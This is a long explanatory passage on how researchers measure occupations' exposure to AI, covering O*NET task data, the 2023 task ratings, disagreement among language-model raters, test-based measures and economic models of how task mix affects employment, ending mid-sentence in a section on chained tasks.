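# Measuring AI Exposure in Work by Occupation, Task and Worker

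## What AI exposure means and the units it is measured in

AI exposure is the degree to which artificial intelligence could do, or substantially speed up, the tasks that make up a piece of work. Economists, government researchers and AI companies express it as a score for a task, an occupation, a worker or a firm. A high score is not a forecast of job losses. According to *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, a column from the Washington economic research organisation Equitable Growth, the scores are popular because nobody collects detailed measurements of how workers use AI or how firms introduce it, so researchers estimate where it might matter.

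Estimates of AI exposure are usually presented to the public as a share of jobs. *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports that 5.5% of jobs in high-income countries have high exposure to AI, against 0.4% in low-income countries. Researchers probably did not score the jobs themselves to get such a figure. In one method that the review describes, Paweł Gmyrek and colleagues took the written task list of each occupation in an international classification, asked ChatGPT how far generative AI could automate each task, and averaged the answers, weighting every task equally. A researcher can then set a cut-off, call the occupations above it highly exposed, and add up the people who work in them. Researchers using this method do not observe what individual workers do, so everyone in an occupation gets the same score, including those who never do the tasks that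 raised it.

### Tasks, jobs, occupations and workers

A task is one piece of work, such as calculating the area of a heart valve from measurements of blood flow. A job is the set of tasks and duties that one person performs, or should perform, for an employer or in self-employment, according to the International Labour Organization (ILO) definition given by Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training. An occupation is a class of similar jobs. The ILO's classification, ISCO, groups jobs by their tasks and duties, according to Eurostat's *International standard classification of occupations (ISCO)* (2024). The worker is the person, who may hold two jobs, or one that has come to differ greatly from its official description.

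The United States equivalent of ISCO is the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), whose rules for borderline cases affect which exposure score a worker gets. When a job fits two occupations, the Bureau of Labor Statistics instructs coders to choose the one that requires more skill, and to go by time spent only if the skill requirements do not measurably differ. Someone who does bookkeeping four days a week and more skilled accounting on the fifth would therefore be classified as an accountant and get the accountant's score for all five days. The Bureau's *2018 SOC User Guide Classification Principles and Coding Guidelines* (2017) puts a warehouse team leader who supervises for less than 80% of the time in the same occupation as the rest of the team.

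The reason for scoring tasks comes from labour economics. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane separated routine tasks, which a programmer can write out as explicit rules for a machine, from non-routine tasks, which are hard to write out this way. They argued that computers replace people in routine tasks and help them with many non-routine ones, so a new technology's effect on an occupation depends on the occupation's mix of tasks. Researchers still use this task-based approach, but language models have changed where the line between the two kinds of task falls. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, these models pick up implicit rules from large amounts of data, so they can do cognitive tasks that nobody had managed to write out as instructions.

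Later economists, notably Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, built it into a model of the firm. For each task, the firm compares the cost of a worker with the cost of a machine and uses whichever is cheaper. But it cannot substitute one task for another. In the review's example of a car assembly line, welding the chassis does not make up for leaving out the brakes. When AI improves or gets cheaper, individual tasks move from worker to machine while the rest of the job remains, and new tasks may appear. An occupation's exposure score is roughly an estimate of how much of its current task list could move to a machine or be done faster. It does not cover what the employer then does with the workers.

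### O*NET and the occupational codes

Most task-based scores start from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the tasks that make them up. It replaced the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, whose roughly 12,000 occupations its developers condensed to about a tenth as many. O*NET now lists 1,016 occupational titles and has detailed data for 923 of them. Version 30.2, from February 2026, contains 18,796 task statements, or about twenty per occupation, according to O*NET's *Data Dictionary* (2026). Each statement belongs to exactly one occupation, so the total is a count of occupation-task pairs, and similar tasks in two occupations are counted separately. The total changes with every release. O*NET's *Task Statements* file for version 31.0, from August 2026, has 18,838.

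Job holders and occupational experts rate the tasks for relevance, importance and frequency. O*NET calls a task "core" if its relevance reaches 67% and its mean importance is at least 3.0, and "supplemental" otherwise. The frequency scale has seven steps, from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". None of these ratings measures the share of working time a task takes. For example, a van driver may check the tyres and drive every day, so both tasks get the same frequency rating, even though the check takes two minutes and the driving takes most of the shift. Researchers who want to weight tasks by time have to estimate the time themselves.

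The ratings also have survey error. For one task in a transport occupation, O*NET reports that 83% of job holders perform it daily, based on a sample of 61, with a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 96%. Some tasks have no ratings. The dictionary's example entries for cardiologists, which analysts supplied in December 2025, lack even the core or supplemental label, so averaging them requires another rule for the weights. O*NET also updates the ratings in batches. The August 2026 release refreshed the task ratings of 205 occupations, according to O*NET's *What's New?*.

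Because each task statement belongs to a single occupation, O*NET has a second set of categories that cut across occupations. It contains 2,087 detailed work activities, which nest inside 332 intermediate activities, which nest inside 41 general ones. For example, O*NET's *DWA Reference* lists the detailed activity "Review art or design materials" under "Study details of artistic productions", which falls under "Getting Information". A task can link to more than one detailed activity. O*NET's *Tasks to DWAs* links adult basic education instructors' task of observing and evaluating students' work to both "Monitor student performance" and "Evaluate student work".

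Different measures use different levels of this hierarchy. Pew Research Center rated the exposure of the 41 general activities. OpenAI's *Work at the frontier* matches each message in a sample of work-related messages to the closest detailed activity. The broad categories are easier to rate, but "Getting Information" gets the same rating for a librarian and a police detective, regardless of how much weight the activity has in each occupation.

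Converting exposure scores into numbers of workers requires employment figures, which O*NET does not have. Employment data use six-digit SOC codes, some of which O*NET extends to eight digits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the example of chief executives, SOC code 11-1011, and chief sustainability officers, whom O*NET lists separately as 11-1011.03. There is no separate employment count for sustainability officers, so the bureau's matching method keeps the entry for chief executives and discards the narrower one. SOC categories that end in "all other" have employment figures but no O*NET data at that level. When the bureau matched O*NET to its own 2019 employment data, 698 occupations matched one to one, covering 87% of employment. For the rest, the bureau had to blend data or borrow it from neighbouring occupations.

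Many of the employment data are coarser still. The Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate, lists nearly 500 occupations. For other countries, researchers often map US scores to ISCO codes, assuming that an occupation contains the same tasks everywhere. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues say this assumption fails for software work, since an IT developer in India may do a rather different job from one in the United States.

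### Three choices of unit

Researchers studying exposure and employment make three separate choices: which unit to score, which unit to average the scores up to, and which unit's employment, pay or hours to observe. Press reports often confuse these units, which is easy to do because "jobs" can refer to more than one of them.

Exposure studies differ in the unit they score. In a 2017 paper, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne asked machine-learning experts to label some occupations as automatable or not, then trained a classifier to label the rest. They scored whole occupations, so they had no smaller units to average. Edward Felten and colleagues scored human abilities, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness, and combined them into occupation scores using O*NET's importance ratings. The Microsoft paper *Working with AI* (2025) started from the work activities that appeared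 in 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot assistant. All three studies produced one number per occupation, although the numbers came from occupation labels, abilities and chat transcripts respectively.

An occupation's average exposure score doesn't show how exposed tasks are divided among workers. Suppose an occupation has ten equally weighted tasks and AI could do five of them, for a score of 0.5. That score is correct whether every worker spends half the week on exposed tasks, or half the workers do only exposed tasks and the other half do none. An employer could run the workplace with half the staff and no reorganisation only in the second case. Each worker would have to be scored separately to show this difference.

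Researchers settle on occupations largely because of the available data. A review of the evidence by the Brookings research institute notes that labour-market data are more available for occupations and industries than for skills or tasks. But outcomes can be measured at a different level. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen joined occupational scores to payroll records from ADP and compared employment by age group. A 23-year-old and a 50-year-old in the same occupation have the same score, so the score alone cannot explain a difference in their prospects. The younger worker may do more exposed tasks, employers may find it easier to stop recruiting than to dismiss staff, or the cause may have nothing to do with AI. Firm-level outcomes add a further complication, because one company can cut jobs in an occupation while its competitors add them.

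### Capability, adoption and substitution

Capability is what AI can do when given a task. Adoption is a worker's or firm's actual use of AI. Substitution is AI doing work that a person was paid to do, or would have been hired to do. Scores built from ratings concern only capability. They leave out cost, law, habit and the quality of a firm's software, all of which can keep a feasible task from being automated. They also assume that work stays organised as it is now, though a firm that adopts AI seriously may reorganise it so that some of the rated tasks no longer exist.

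Brookings reports that several clerical and administrative occupations rank high on exposure but low on current use, and it cites Census Bureau figures from 2026 showing that under a fifth of US firms use AI in any capacity. Using AI does not necessarily reduce paid work either. A person may have AI carry out a task (automation) or do the task with its help (augmentation), and even automation need not reduce anyone's paid work if the person has plenty else to do.

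When AI does substitute for human work, it can do so in several ways, some harder to detect than others. AI may take over a task while the worker keeps the same job and hours, which leaves payroll data unchanged. An employer may cut hours, give freelancers fewer commissions, leave a post unfilled or cut an existing job. When a post goes unfilled, nobody is dismissed, and the applicant who would have been hired never learns of the loss. Only job cuts reliably make the news, and company announcements are poor evidence of their cause, since a chief executive can more comfortably attribute layoffs to AI than to over-hiring during the pandemic.

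### Sources of data and statistical terms

Measures of AI exposure use four kinds of data. Task ratings record whether a person or a language model judges, from a task's written description, that AI could do it. Skills surveys, such as the OECD's PIAAC and the World Bank's STEP, record the skills and work of individual people, so they can show differences within an occupation. Surveys of AI use record whether workers or employers report using AI, and sometimes how often and for what. Usage logs record what people asked a particular AI product to do, which researchers then classify by task or work activity.

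Comparing these measures with each other, or with employment, involves correlation, R² and fixed effects. Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship. R², the share of variation explained, is the fraction of the differences in an outcome that a score accounts for. With a single score, R² is the square of the correlation, so a score with a correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the differences. Fixed effects are separate baselines for each occupation, firm or month, which remove whatever is constant about that unit from the comparison.

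Difference-in-differences compares changes over time in two groups. If employment falls by 5% in highly exposed occupations and by 2% in less exposed ones over the same period, the estimate is the difference, 3 percentage points. Attributing those 3 points to AI requires assuming that employment in the two groups would have changed at the same rate without it. That is a strong assumption for the years after 2022, because exposed occupations may also differ from the others in how much their employers over-hired in the pandemic, how easily the work can be done from home, and how much tariffs affect them.

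## Rating tasks and averaging them into occupations

The most widely cited task ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, most of them OpenAI researchers. The paper rates each task in O*NET by whether access to a large language model, or to software built on one, would let a person finish it in half the time or less at equal quality. Quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Raters had to imagine a model like those then available in ChatGPT, which meant GPT-3.5.

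Researchers still use these ratings. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) chart studies from 2024 to 2026 by universities, governments and AI companies that build on the ratings, and warn that such studies often leave out the limits stated in the original paper. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (November 2026), which compares AI exposure with working conditions, uses the 2023 ratings as its main measure. An "AI exposure" figure in a current study may therefore rest on judgements about software from more than three years ago.

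### The test and the raters

Raters put each task in one of four classes:

- E0, no exposure: the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- E1, direct exposure: a chatbot such as ChatGPT is enough to halve the time.
- E2, exposure through added software: the chatbot alone is not enough, but software built on top of the model could halve the time.
- E3, exposure through images: the saving depends on a system that can read or produce images.

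Eloundou and colleagues merged E3 into E2 in all their analyses, leaving three grades. Translating a letter would probably be E1. Answering a customer's question about a late parcel might need a model connected to the shipping records, which would make it E2. Loading the van is E0.

The group calls the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because raters could easily interpret it, and set it high because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates. In a trial set they labelled themselves, passing the threshold corresponded closely to software being able to do the core of the task or nearly all of it. E2 is harder to judge, because a rater has to consider software that may not exist yet and can always imagine more software.

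People and GPT-4 did the rating separately. The researchers labelled activities that plainly need physical effort or dexterity, and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI labelled the rest. These human raters mostly labelled O*NET's detailed work activities, not the 19,265 tasks then in the database, and usually did not know which occupation an activity belonged to. This caused some odd results. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier, who hands over money in person, and an online merchant, who does everything on a computer. The researchers collected extra labels where disagreement was large, but concede that their raters were more familiar with language models than with the jobs.

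GPT-4 rated every pairing of task and occupation. Its instructions differed slightly from those given to the human raters, because the researchers had adjusted the wording until GPT-4's answers agreed better with a sample of their own labels. Some of the agreement between GPT-4 and the human raters therefore comes from this adjustment.

GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on whether a chatbot alone is enough (E1 or not) for 80.8% of tasks. Both gave the E1 label to about 15% of tasks, and two raters assigning it at random at that rate would already agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between the two sets of labels was only 0.22. When E1 and E2 are counted together, agreement was 82.1% and the correlation was 0.65, so people and GPT-4 were much closer on whether AI could help at all than on whether it could help without extra software.

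Eloundou and colleagues did not study the disagreements closely, but they noticed that raters tended to have trouble with certain kinds of task. Some, such as meetings and negotiations, would require several people to change their habits before a model was useful. Others were decisions and counselling, where a rule or norm calls for human judgement, and bookings, which older software already handles. In these cases, raters may have agreed about what a language model can do but differed on whether the time saved should count.

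### From task grades to an occupation score

To average the grades, the group turned them into numbers. All three of their scores count E0 as 0 and E1 as 1. The scores differ only in the value of E2, which is 0 in alpha, 0.5 in beta and 1 in zeta. Alpha is meant as a lower bound and zeta as an upper bound. Beta gives E2 partial weight because somebody still has to invest in building the extra software, but the group did not derive the 0.5 from data.

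An occupation's score is the weighted average of its task scores:

exposure = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s is the score of a task, w is the share of working time that the task takes, and the shares add up to 1. Take an invented insurance clerk with four tasks:

| Task | Time share | Class | Alpha | Beta | Zeta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing letters to claimants | 0.4 | E1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
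| Updating files in the insurer's own system | 0.3 | E2 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Inspecting damage on site | 0.2 | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checking claims against policy records | 0.1 | E2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| **Occupation score** | 1.0 | | **0.4** | **0.6** | **0.8** |

If a researcher counts an occupation as exposed when it scores 0.5 or above, insurance clerks are exposed under beta and zeta but not under alpha, even though the work and the technology are the same in all three columns. A score of 0.6 also does not mean that AI would save 60% of the clerk's hours, because a task gets the full score of 1 once AI halves the time it takes.

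The choice of weights can change the result just as much. Eloundou and colleagues had no data on the share of time workers spend on each task, so they gave O*NET's core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones, and in some analyses weighted all tasks equally. Equal weights would lower the clerk's beta score from 0.6 to 0.5, which meets a threshold of "at least half" but not one of "more than half". The researchers also tried weighting tasks by O*NET's importance ratings, which did not significantly change their findings. They acknowledge, though, that ignoring importance has odd effects, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

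Later researchers have tried to estimate more accurately the share of time workers spend on each task, and *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) describes two attempts. Massenkoff and McCrory, at Anthropic, asked the company's model Claude to estimate how long each task takes, which adds a second layer of model judgement. Bouquet and Sheffi derived the shares from workers' answers to O*NET's questions on task frequency, but converting frequency into time still requires an assumption about how long each task lasts.

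Across all occupations, the average alpha score was 0.14 with both human and GPT-4 ratings. The average beta was 0.30 with human ratings and 0.34 with GPT-4 ratings, and the average zeta was 0.46 and 0.55, respectively. Scores rise with the preparation a job requires. Beta averaged 0.06 in occupations that need little or none, such as dishwashing, and about 0.5 in those that typically require a bachelor's degree. The two sets of ratings differed most visibly at the top of the scale, where GPT-4 ratings gave 86 occupations a zeta of 100% and human ratings gave 15 that score.

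### Scores that do without task ratings

Two older measures, which researchers still compare with the 2023 scores, score occupations without anyone judging whether AI could do their tasks. For the ability scores of Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, crowd workers judged how closely applications of AI, such as image recognition, relate to each ability. Nurses and call-centre agents both need oral comprehension, so progress in speech recognition raises the scores of both occupations, although only the agents do most of their job by phone.

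Michael Webb scored occupations by how much the wording of their O*NET task descriptions overlaps with the wording of AI patents. Webb also made separate scores for software and robots. A patent shows that an inventor thought an idea was worth protecting, not that the idea had become a working product. Webb's 2020 paper also predates ChatGPT.

Eloundou and colleagues tested how well these and other earlier measures, together with pay, accounted for their own scores. The combined R² was between 61% and 73%. Webb's robot score was negatively associated with language-model exposure, as one would expect for physical work, and Webb's AI score had a small positive association. Felten's score added almost nothing once the other measures were included, but this need not mean that it conflicts with the 2023 ratings. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, argues that both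 largely capture how much cognitive work an occupation involves. If so, the other measures may already have captured the information in Felten's score. Rai advises researchers who use either score to control for cognitive content.

*Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) combines several sources into one corrected score. The GPT-4 and GPT-5 ratings correlate with it at 0.96, while Webb's AI score, which is based on patents, correlates with it at 0.07. The 0.96 partly reflects similarity among language-model ratings, because they make up most of the combined sources. The 0.07 is more informative, because it means that a researcher who replaces the GPT ratings with Webb's score will be studying a largely different set of occupations. The low correlation does not show which measure is better, and Rai notes that nobody has established the validity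 of the patent measure either.

### The same test with different raters

Many later studies use the GPT-4 version of the scores, so their results may depend on the choice of model. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, apply the 2023 test to the same tasks. The models agreed on as few as 57% of the labels, and mean exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51.

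Exposure scores for individual occupations varied widely between models. According to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, economists were 10% exposed in GPT-4's ratings, just over 50% in GPT-5's and 80% in Claude's. Accountants scored high with Claude and much lower with Gemini. *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an account of the study from Yin's university, Northwestern, reports that one model put 3% of occupations at high risk and another put 51%.

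Yin's article for IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), describes "14% to 51%" as a share of occupations, whereas Northwestern describes it as the share of the average job's tasks. Northwestern's reading fits the published 3.6-fold spread in mean exposure, since 51 is about 3.6 times 14.

Newer models might report more exposure because AI has improved since 2023, but that can't explain the gap between three models that all came out in 2025. Some of that gap seems to come from the kind of work being rated. Lund and colleagues report that the models mostly agreed on purely physical and purely linguistic work, and disagreed most on supervisors and on occupations that mix thinking with physical tasks. In those jobs, a one-line description leaves the rater to infer much of what the task involves.

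Yin and colleagues then used each set of ratings to make a difference-in-differences estimate of AI's effect on employment. Changing only the rater changed the size of the estimate by a factor of up to 2.4 in data on individuals. In data on counties, it changed the estimate from a statistically significant negative effect to a positive one that was not significant. Yin's IZA article says that one model predicted employment losses and another predicted gains. This is slightly too strong, because a positive estimate that is not significant is compatible with no effect.

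Yin and colleagues also object that the method is circular, because it uses AI to measure the reach of AI. They warn against simply rerunning the old test with a newer model, because any change in the scores would mix progress in AI with differences in how the two models rate tasks. They recommend publishing results from several models.

Other researchers have found more stability. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, had nine models rate 1,100 combinations of task and occupation group for Britain. They lowered the threshold to a 25% time saving and let each model spread its answer over the four classes as probabilities. The rankings from any two models correlated at between 0.74 and 0.92, but the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38% depending on the model. Rerunning the same model with the same prompt made little difference.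 Switching to another version from the same company changed the ratings as much as switching companies did, so using only one company's models doesn't avoid the problem.

Henseke and colleagues therefore use an occupation's rank instead of its score, and run each analysis nine times, once with each model's ratings. The choice of model mattered more for some questions than others. With all nine sets of ratings, pay in more exposed occupations fell relative to pay in less exposed ones after 2022, although that decline began before ChatGPT. For online job adverts, the results depended on the model. When the analysis controlled for how easily the work can be done from home, seven models' ratings gave a significant positive association between exposure and vacancies, and two gave a small negative one.

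Asking more precise questions may help more than using a better model. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, rated how feasible it would be to train an AI on each task by reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through trial and feedback. Their raters first gave a zero to any task that needs a body. They then scored each remaining task from 1 to 10 on eight criteria, such as whether anyone can verify the result and whether software can simulate the setting. Scores from Gemini 3.8 Flash correlated at 0.97 with those from two other models.

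Some of that agreement was easy to reach, because about 44% of tasks failed the physical check and the models rarely disagreed about which ones. The result is still far from 57%, which suggests that part of the spread Yin and colleagues found comes from the looseness of the 2023 question. But if every model overrates what AI can do in, say, legal work, averaging nine of them preserves the mistake. Henseke and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot detect a bias that all raters share.

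### Giving raters evidence

One response is to give the rater evidence. For *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) collected about 34,000 news articles and 19,000 research abstracts on AI. For every task in O*NET 30.2, software retrieved the most relevant items and passed them to a language model, along with O*NET's survey data on working conditions in the occupation. The model then chose a class. The researchers also updated the classes. Direct exposure (E1) is now judged against an AI agent that can use a browser and ordinary office software, so some tasks that needed special software in 2023 no longer do.

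Evidence made the ratings steadier. Raising the models' temperature, which controls how random their answers are, changed more than 20% of the labels without evidence and less than 1.6% with it. The models also became more conservative, putting many more tasks in E0 than GPT-4 had in 2023.

It is harder to say whether the new labels are more accurate. Mouchel and colleagues took 200 cases in which evidence had changed the label and had five people choose between the two versions. The majority preferred the evidence-based label in 70.1% of cases and the other in 24.3%. However, the five were authors and members of the research group, and they agreed with one another only moderately. The new scores also correlate better with actual use of Claude, by 3.5% to 9.2% depending on the model. That is weak support for a measure of capability because, as the group accepts, people may not yet use AI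 for things it can already do. News coverage is also thin for physical and little-discussed occupations, so the model still has to label them mostly without that evidence.

### Testing tasks instead of rating them

A test removes the need to guess, because the model does the task and someone who knows the work marks the result. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), an MIT study, is the broadest test of this kind so far. The researchers wrote 12,078 concrete examples of 6,648 O*NET tasks, and five models from a pool of 41 attempted each example. People with relevant job experience first judged whether the example was realistic, then marked each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. A mark of 7 means the answer is usable as it stands, 8 that it matches an average worker's and 9 that it is better. Across more than 60,000 marks, 60% of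 answers were usable without edits, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's and 27% were better.

These percentages can't simply replace exposure scores, because they measure the quality of a model's answer rather than the time it saves. A draft that needs some correction gets a mark between 4 and 6 and counts as a failure, yet it might easily halve the time the task takes, which would make the task E1. The test can also overstate the time saved. Every example contained all the information needed, whereas office workers may spend much of their time finding it, and models had to answer in 700 words or fewer. The group excluded work that depends on opening files, using other software or going back and forth with colleagues.

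The choice of tasks also affects the results. GPT-4 screened O*NET and kept only the tasks where it estimated a time saving of at least 10%, so any task it wrongly ruled out was never tested. This screening explains why models succeeded more often in installation, maintenance and repair (69.0%) than in law (49.8%). The tested tasks for repair workers are those with a substantial written part, and they leave out the repairs themselves. To get an exposure score for the whole occupation, a researcher would have to add back the untested tasks and decide how much time each one takes, which raises the weighting problem again.

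Results are quite different when the test covers a whole piece of commissioned work. Lund and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, in which AI agents attempt real remote-work projects. When the index was published in 2025, the best agents completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. Much of the difference between 60% and 2.5% probably arises because "task" can mean either a self-contained written answer or a finished project.

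Test results go out of date, as ratings do, but it is clearer which date they apply to. Mertens and colleagues found that the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Repeating the tests for newer models is expensive. Even with more than 60,000 marks, the study covers only about a third of O*NET's task list.

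### What the average takes for granted

Averaging treats everyone in an occupation as doing the same mix of tasks, however the tasks were scored, so a cut-off can misclassify individual workers. Suppose one insurance clerk in the example never leaves the office and divides the inspection time among the other three tasks in proportion to their existing shares. That clerk's beta score is 0.75, while a colleague who spends half the week inspecting damage scores 0.375. The published score for both is 0.6, so a researcher using a cut-off of 0.5 would wrongly count the second clerk as exposed.

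The average also assumes that the list of tasks is complete and that each task can be judged on its own. Eloundou and colleagues say they do not know how far occupations can be broken down into tasks, and that if the breakdown is wrong, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". Some tasks can start only when others are finished, and a list of tasks leaves out the tacit knowledge that connects them.

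Task lists also change, and O*NET's is now several hundred entries shorter than the one GPT-4 rated. A researcher who joins the 2023 scores to 2026 employment figures assumes that accountants or translators still do the tasks on the 2023 list, in the same proportions. That assumption is weakest in occupations where AI has already changed the work. Some work is also missing from the list. Lund and colleagues point out that O*NET has no separate category for the data workers who label and check AI companies' training data.

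## From faster tasks to fewer workers

Two occupations with the same average exposure can lose very different amounts of work, because the average doesn't capture how their tasks fit together. For example, suppose two jobs each consist of four tasks of ten hours a week. Both have an average exposure of 0.5, but every task in the "even" job is half exposed to AI, while the "split" job has two fully exposed tasks and two with no exposure.

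Economists have several accounts of what AI would do to jobs like these. The accounts differ in their assumptions about how tasks depend on each other and in what "half exposed" means.

### Tasks that simply add up

The simplest account treats tasks as separate pieces of work. A half-exposed task is one that AI lets a person finish in half the time, and a fully exposed task takes no human time at all. The hours of human work that remain are

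hours = 10(1 − e₁) + 10(1 − e₂) + 10(1 − e₃) + 10(1 − e₄)

where e is the exposure of each task. The even job comes to 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 20 hours and the split job to 0 + 0 + 10 + 10 = 20 hours. An employer who wants the same output as before could staff either job with half as many people. If work added up like this, the average would be all that anyone needed to know.

Imas and Shukla (2026), in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, argue that tasks rarely contribute to a job's output independently, because doing one badly lowers the value of the others. For example, a cook who gets one step of a recipe wrong can spoil the whole dish. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, compare 141 countries using averaged scores, but acknowledge that averaging may wrongly imply that tasks do contribute independently.

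### Tasks whose quality multiplies

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described production in which one weak step ruins the whole product. He named the theory after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to AI. In its model, output equals the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together. A worker has a fixed number of hours, and the quality of each task depends on how much time the worker gives it. When a machine takes over a task, it does the task at a fixed quality, and the worker has more time for the remaining tasks.

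Imas and Shukla set out the arithmetic. Suppose a job has n tasks, the worker has h hours and each hour spent on a task adds a units of quality. If the employer automates k tasks at quality θ, then

output = θᵏ × (ah / (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

For the two jobs, a task's exposure means the machine's quality as a fraction of what the worker achieved before. In the split job, the machine matches the worker on two tasks and is useless at the other two. Once the machine takes over the first two, the worker can spend 20 hours instead of 10 on each of the others, which doubles their quality. Output becomes 1 × 1 × 2 × 2, four times what it was.

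In the even job, the machine is half as good as the worker at every task. If it takes over one task, the worker has a third more time for each of the other three, and output becomes 0.5 × (4/3)³, or about 1.19, times its original level. Automating a second task cancels the gain. The employer can therefore gain at most about 19%, before paying for the machine.

Gans and Goldfarb use the term "focus mechanism" for the benefit of the freed time. It makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, so pay can rise even though AI has taken over part of the job. They conclude that averaged exposure scores will overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way.

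The size of the gain depends heavily on the assumption that quality rises in proportion to the time spent. A lawyer who spends twice as long on a client's strategy rarely produces one that is twice as good, so the real gain in a split job would probably be well below fourfold. The benefit also lasts only as long as some tasks still need a person. Gans (2026) cautions in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the effect on pay is harder to predict once an employer could credibly automate everything.

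The number of tasks in a job matters for a related reason. Imas and Shukla imagine a firm that must spend $10 million to automate a task. If 19 other tasks still need a person, the firm saves some time but must keep paying the worker. If it is the only task left, the firm saves the whole wage. They therefore worry more about long-haul truck drivers, whose work is mostly one task, than about management consultants, who have higher exposure scores but do at least seven or eight different things. This is a prediction from their model, which they do not test against employment data.

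### Does concentrated exposure protect jobs?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025), Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues tested whether workers fare better when AI affects only a few of their tasks. They studied publicly traded companies from 2014 to 2023, using about 58 million LinkedIn profiles and 14 million job adverts collected by Revelio Labs, a workforce data company.

To identify the AI that firms were building, they searched the profiles for employees who described developing AI for their employer, and had a language model extract what the AI was for. This produced more than a million uses, such as forecasting fraud in car loans, from about 500,000 positions. They then used software to compare the wording of each use with that of each task in O*NET. They counted a task as exposed to a use if the similarity between the two was in the top 5% of all pairs. Because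 firms build AI for different uses, the same occupation can have one score at JPMorgan Chase and another at Walmart.

The group first compared tasks within a single job. For each firm and occupation, they measured the share of skills in job adverts that related to each task, and how that share changed over five years. For example, they could check whether JPMorgan's adverts for analysts dropped fraud-modelling skills faster than client-communication skills, after subtracting the economy-wide trend for each task. Because they compared tasks within the same firm, occupation and year, a bad year for the firm or a general decline in analyst jobs can't explain the result.

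Relative demand for a task's skills fell by about 2% over five years when the task's exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher. Hampole and colleagues interpret this as AI replacing human work in the task. That seems likely, although employers might also stop listing a skill because every applicant now has it. The result is about the mix of work within a job, so it does not show whether the job lost workers.

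To study employment, they built a model in which workers can move their time from exposed tasks to unexposed ones. Its prediction for an occupation within a firm is roughly

employment growth ≈ −A × mean + B × concentration + effect of the firm's growth

The mean is the familiar weighted average of task exposure. Concentration is the variance of exposure across the tasks:

concentration = w₁(e₁ − mean)² + w₂(e₂ − mean)² + … + wₙ(eₙ − mean)²

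w is each task's weight, taken from O*NET's importance ratings. B is always positive. A is positive if software can replace labour within a task more easily than the firm can replace one occupation's output with another's. For the even job, concentration is 0, because every task has the same exposure. For the split job it is 0.25, the highest possible value with a mean of 0.5. The model therefore predicts lower employment in the even job, where workers cannot move to a less exposed task.

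Testing this is difficult because firms choose where to use AI. A firm might build it for work in which staff are scarce, where employment would have changed anyway. Hampole and colleagues therefore predicted each firm's use of AI from the universities it had recruited from in 2005–2009 and the share of those universities' graduates who later worked in AI. For example, the banks BNY Mellon and State Street do similar business, but BNY Mellon had hired mainly from universities in Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey, and State Street from those in New England. If one group of universities later produced more AI specialists, the bank that recruited there could adopt AI more cheaply. To predict which occupations the AI would affect, they used the exposure of the same occupation at all other firms.

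In the preferred estimate, a one standard deviation rise in mean exposure reduced an occupation's employment within the firm by about 14.5% over five years, while a one standard deviation rise in concentration increased it by about 7.5%. Simple comparisons, made without accounting for firms' reasons for adopting AI, gave smaller effects in the same directions, at 5.7% to 8.7% for the mean and 1.3% to 1.9% for concentration, so the direction of the effects is better established than their size.

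Two real occupations show the same pattern as the invented jobs. Sales managers and telemarketers had similar mean exposure to software that automates customer service, but the managers' exposure was concentrated in fewer tasks, so the model predicts smaller losses for them. Some occupations are harder to separate because the mean and the concentration usually rise together, with a correlation of about 0.67.

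These estimates mostly predate generative AI, and chatbots affect different tasks from earlier AI. The data also miss AI that firms bought from outside, cover only listed companies and over-represent professionals. The percentages compare some occupations with others, so they can't be added up to give the number of jobs lost across the economy.

### Tasks in sequence

The order of tasks also matters, because someone usually has to check what AI produces. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a series of steps. For example, a data scientist may fetch data, analyse it and draft a report. If AI does all three as one run, which the paper calls a chain, the data scientist can check just the report instead of each step.

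The more steps a chain has, the likelier it is that one of them fails. If the worker repeats the whole chain until it succeeds, the expected human time is

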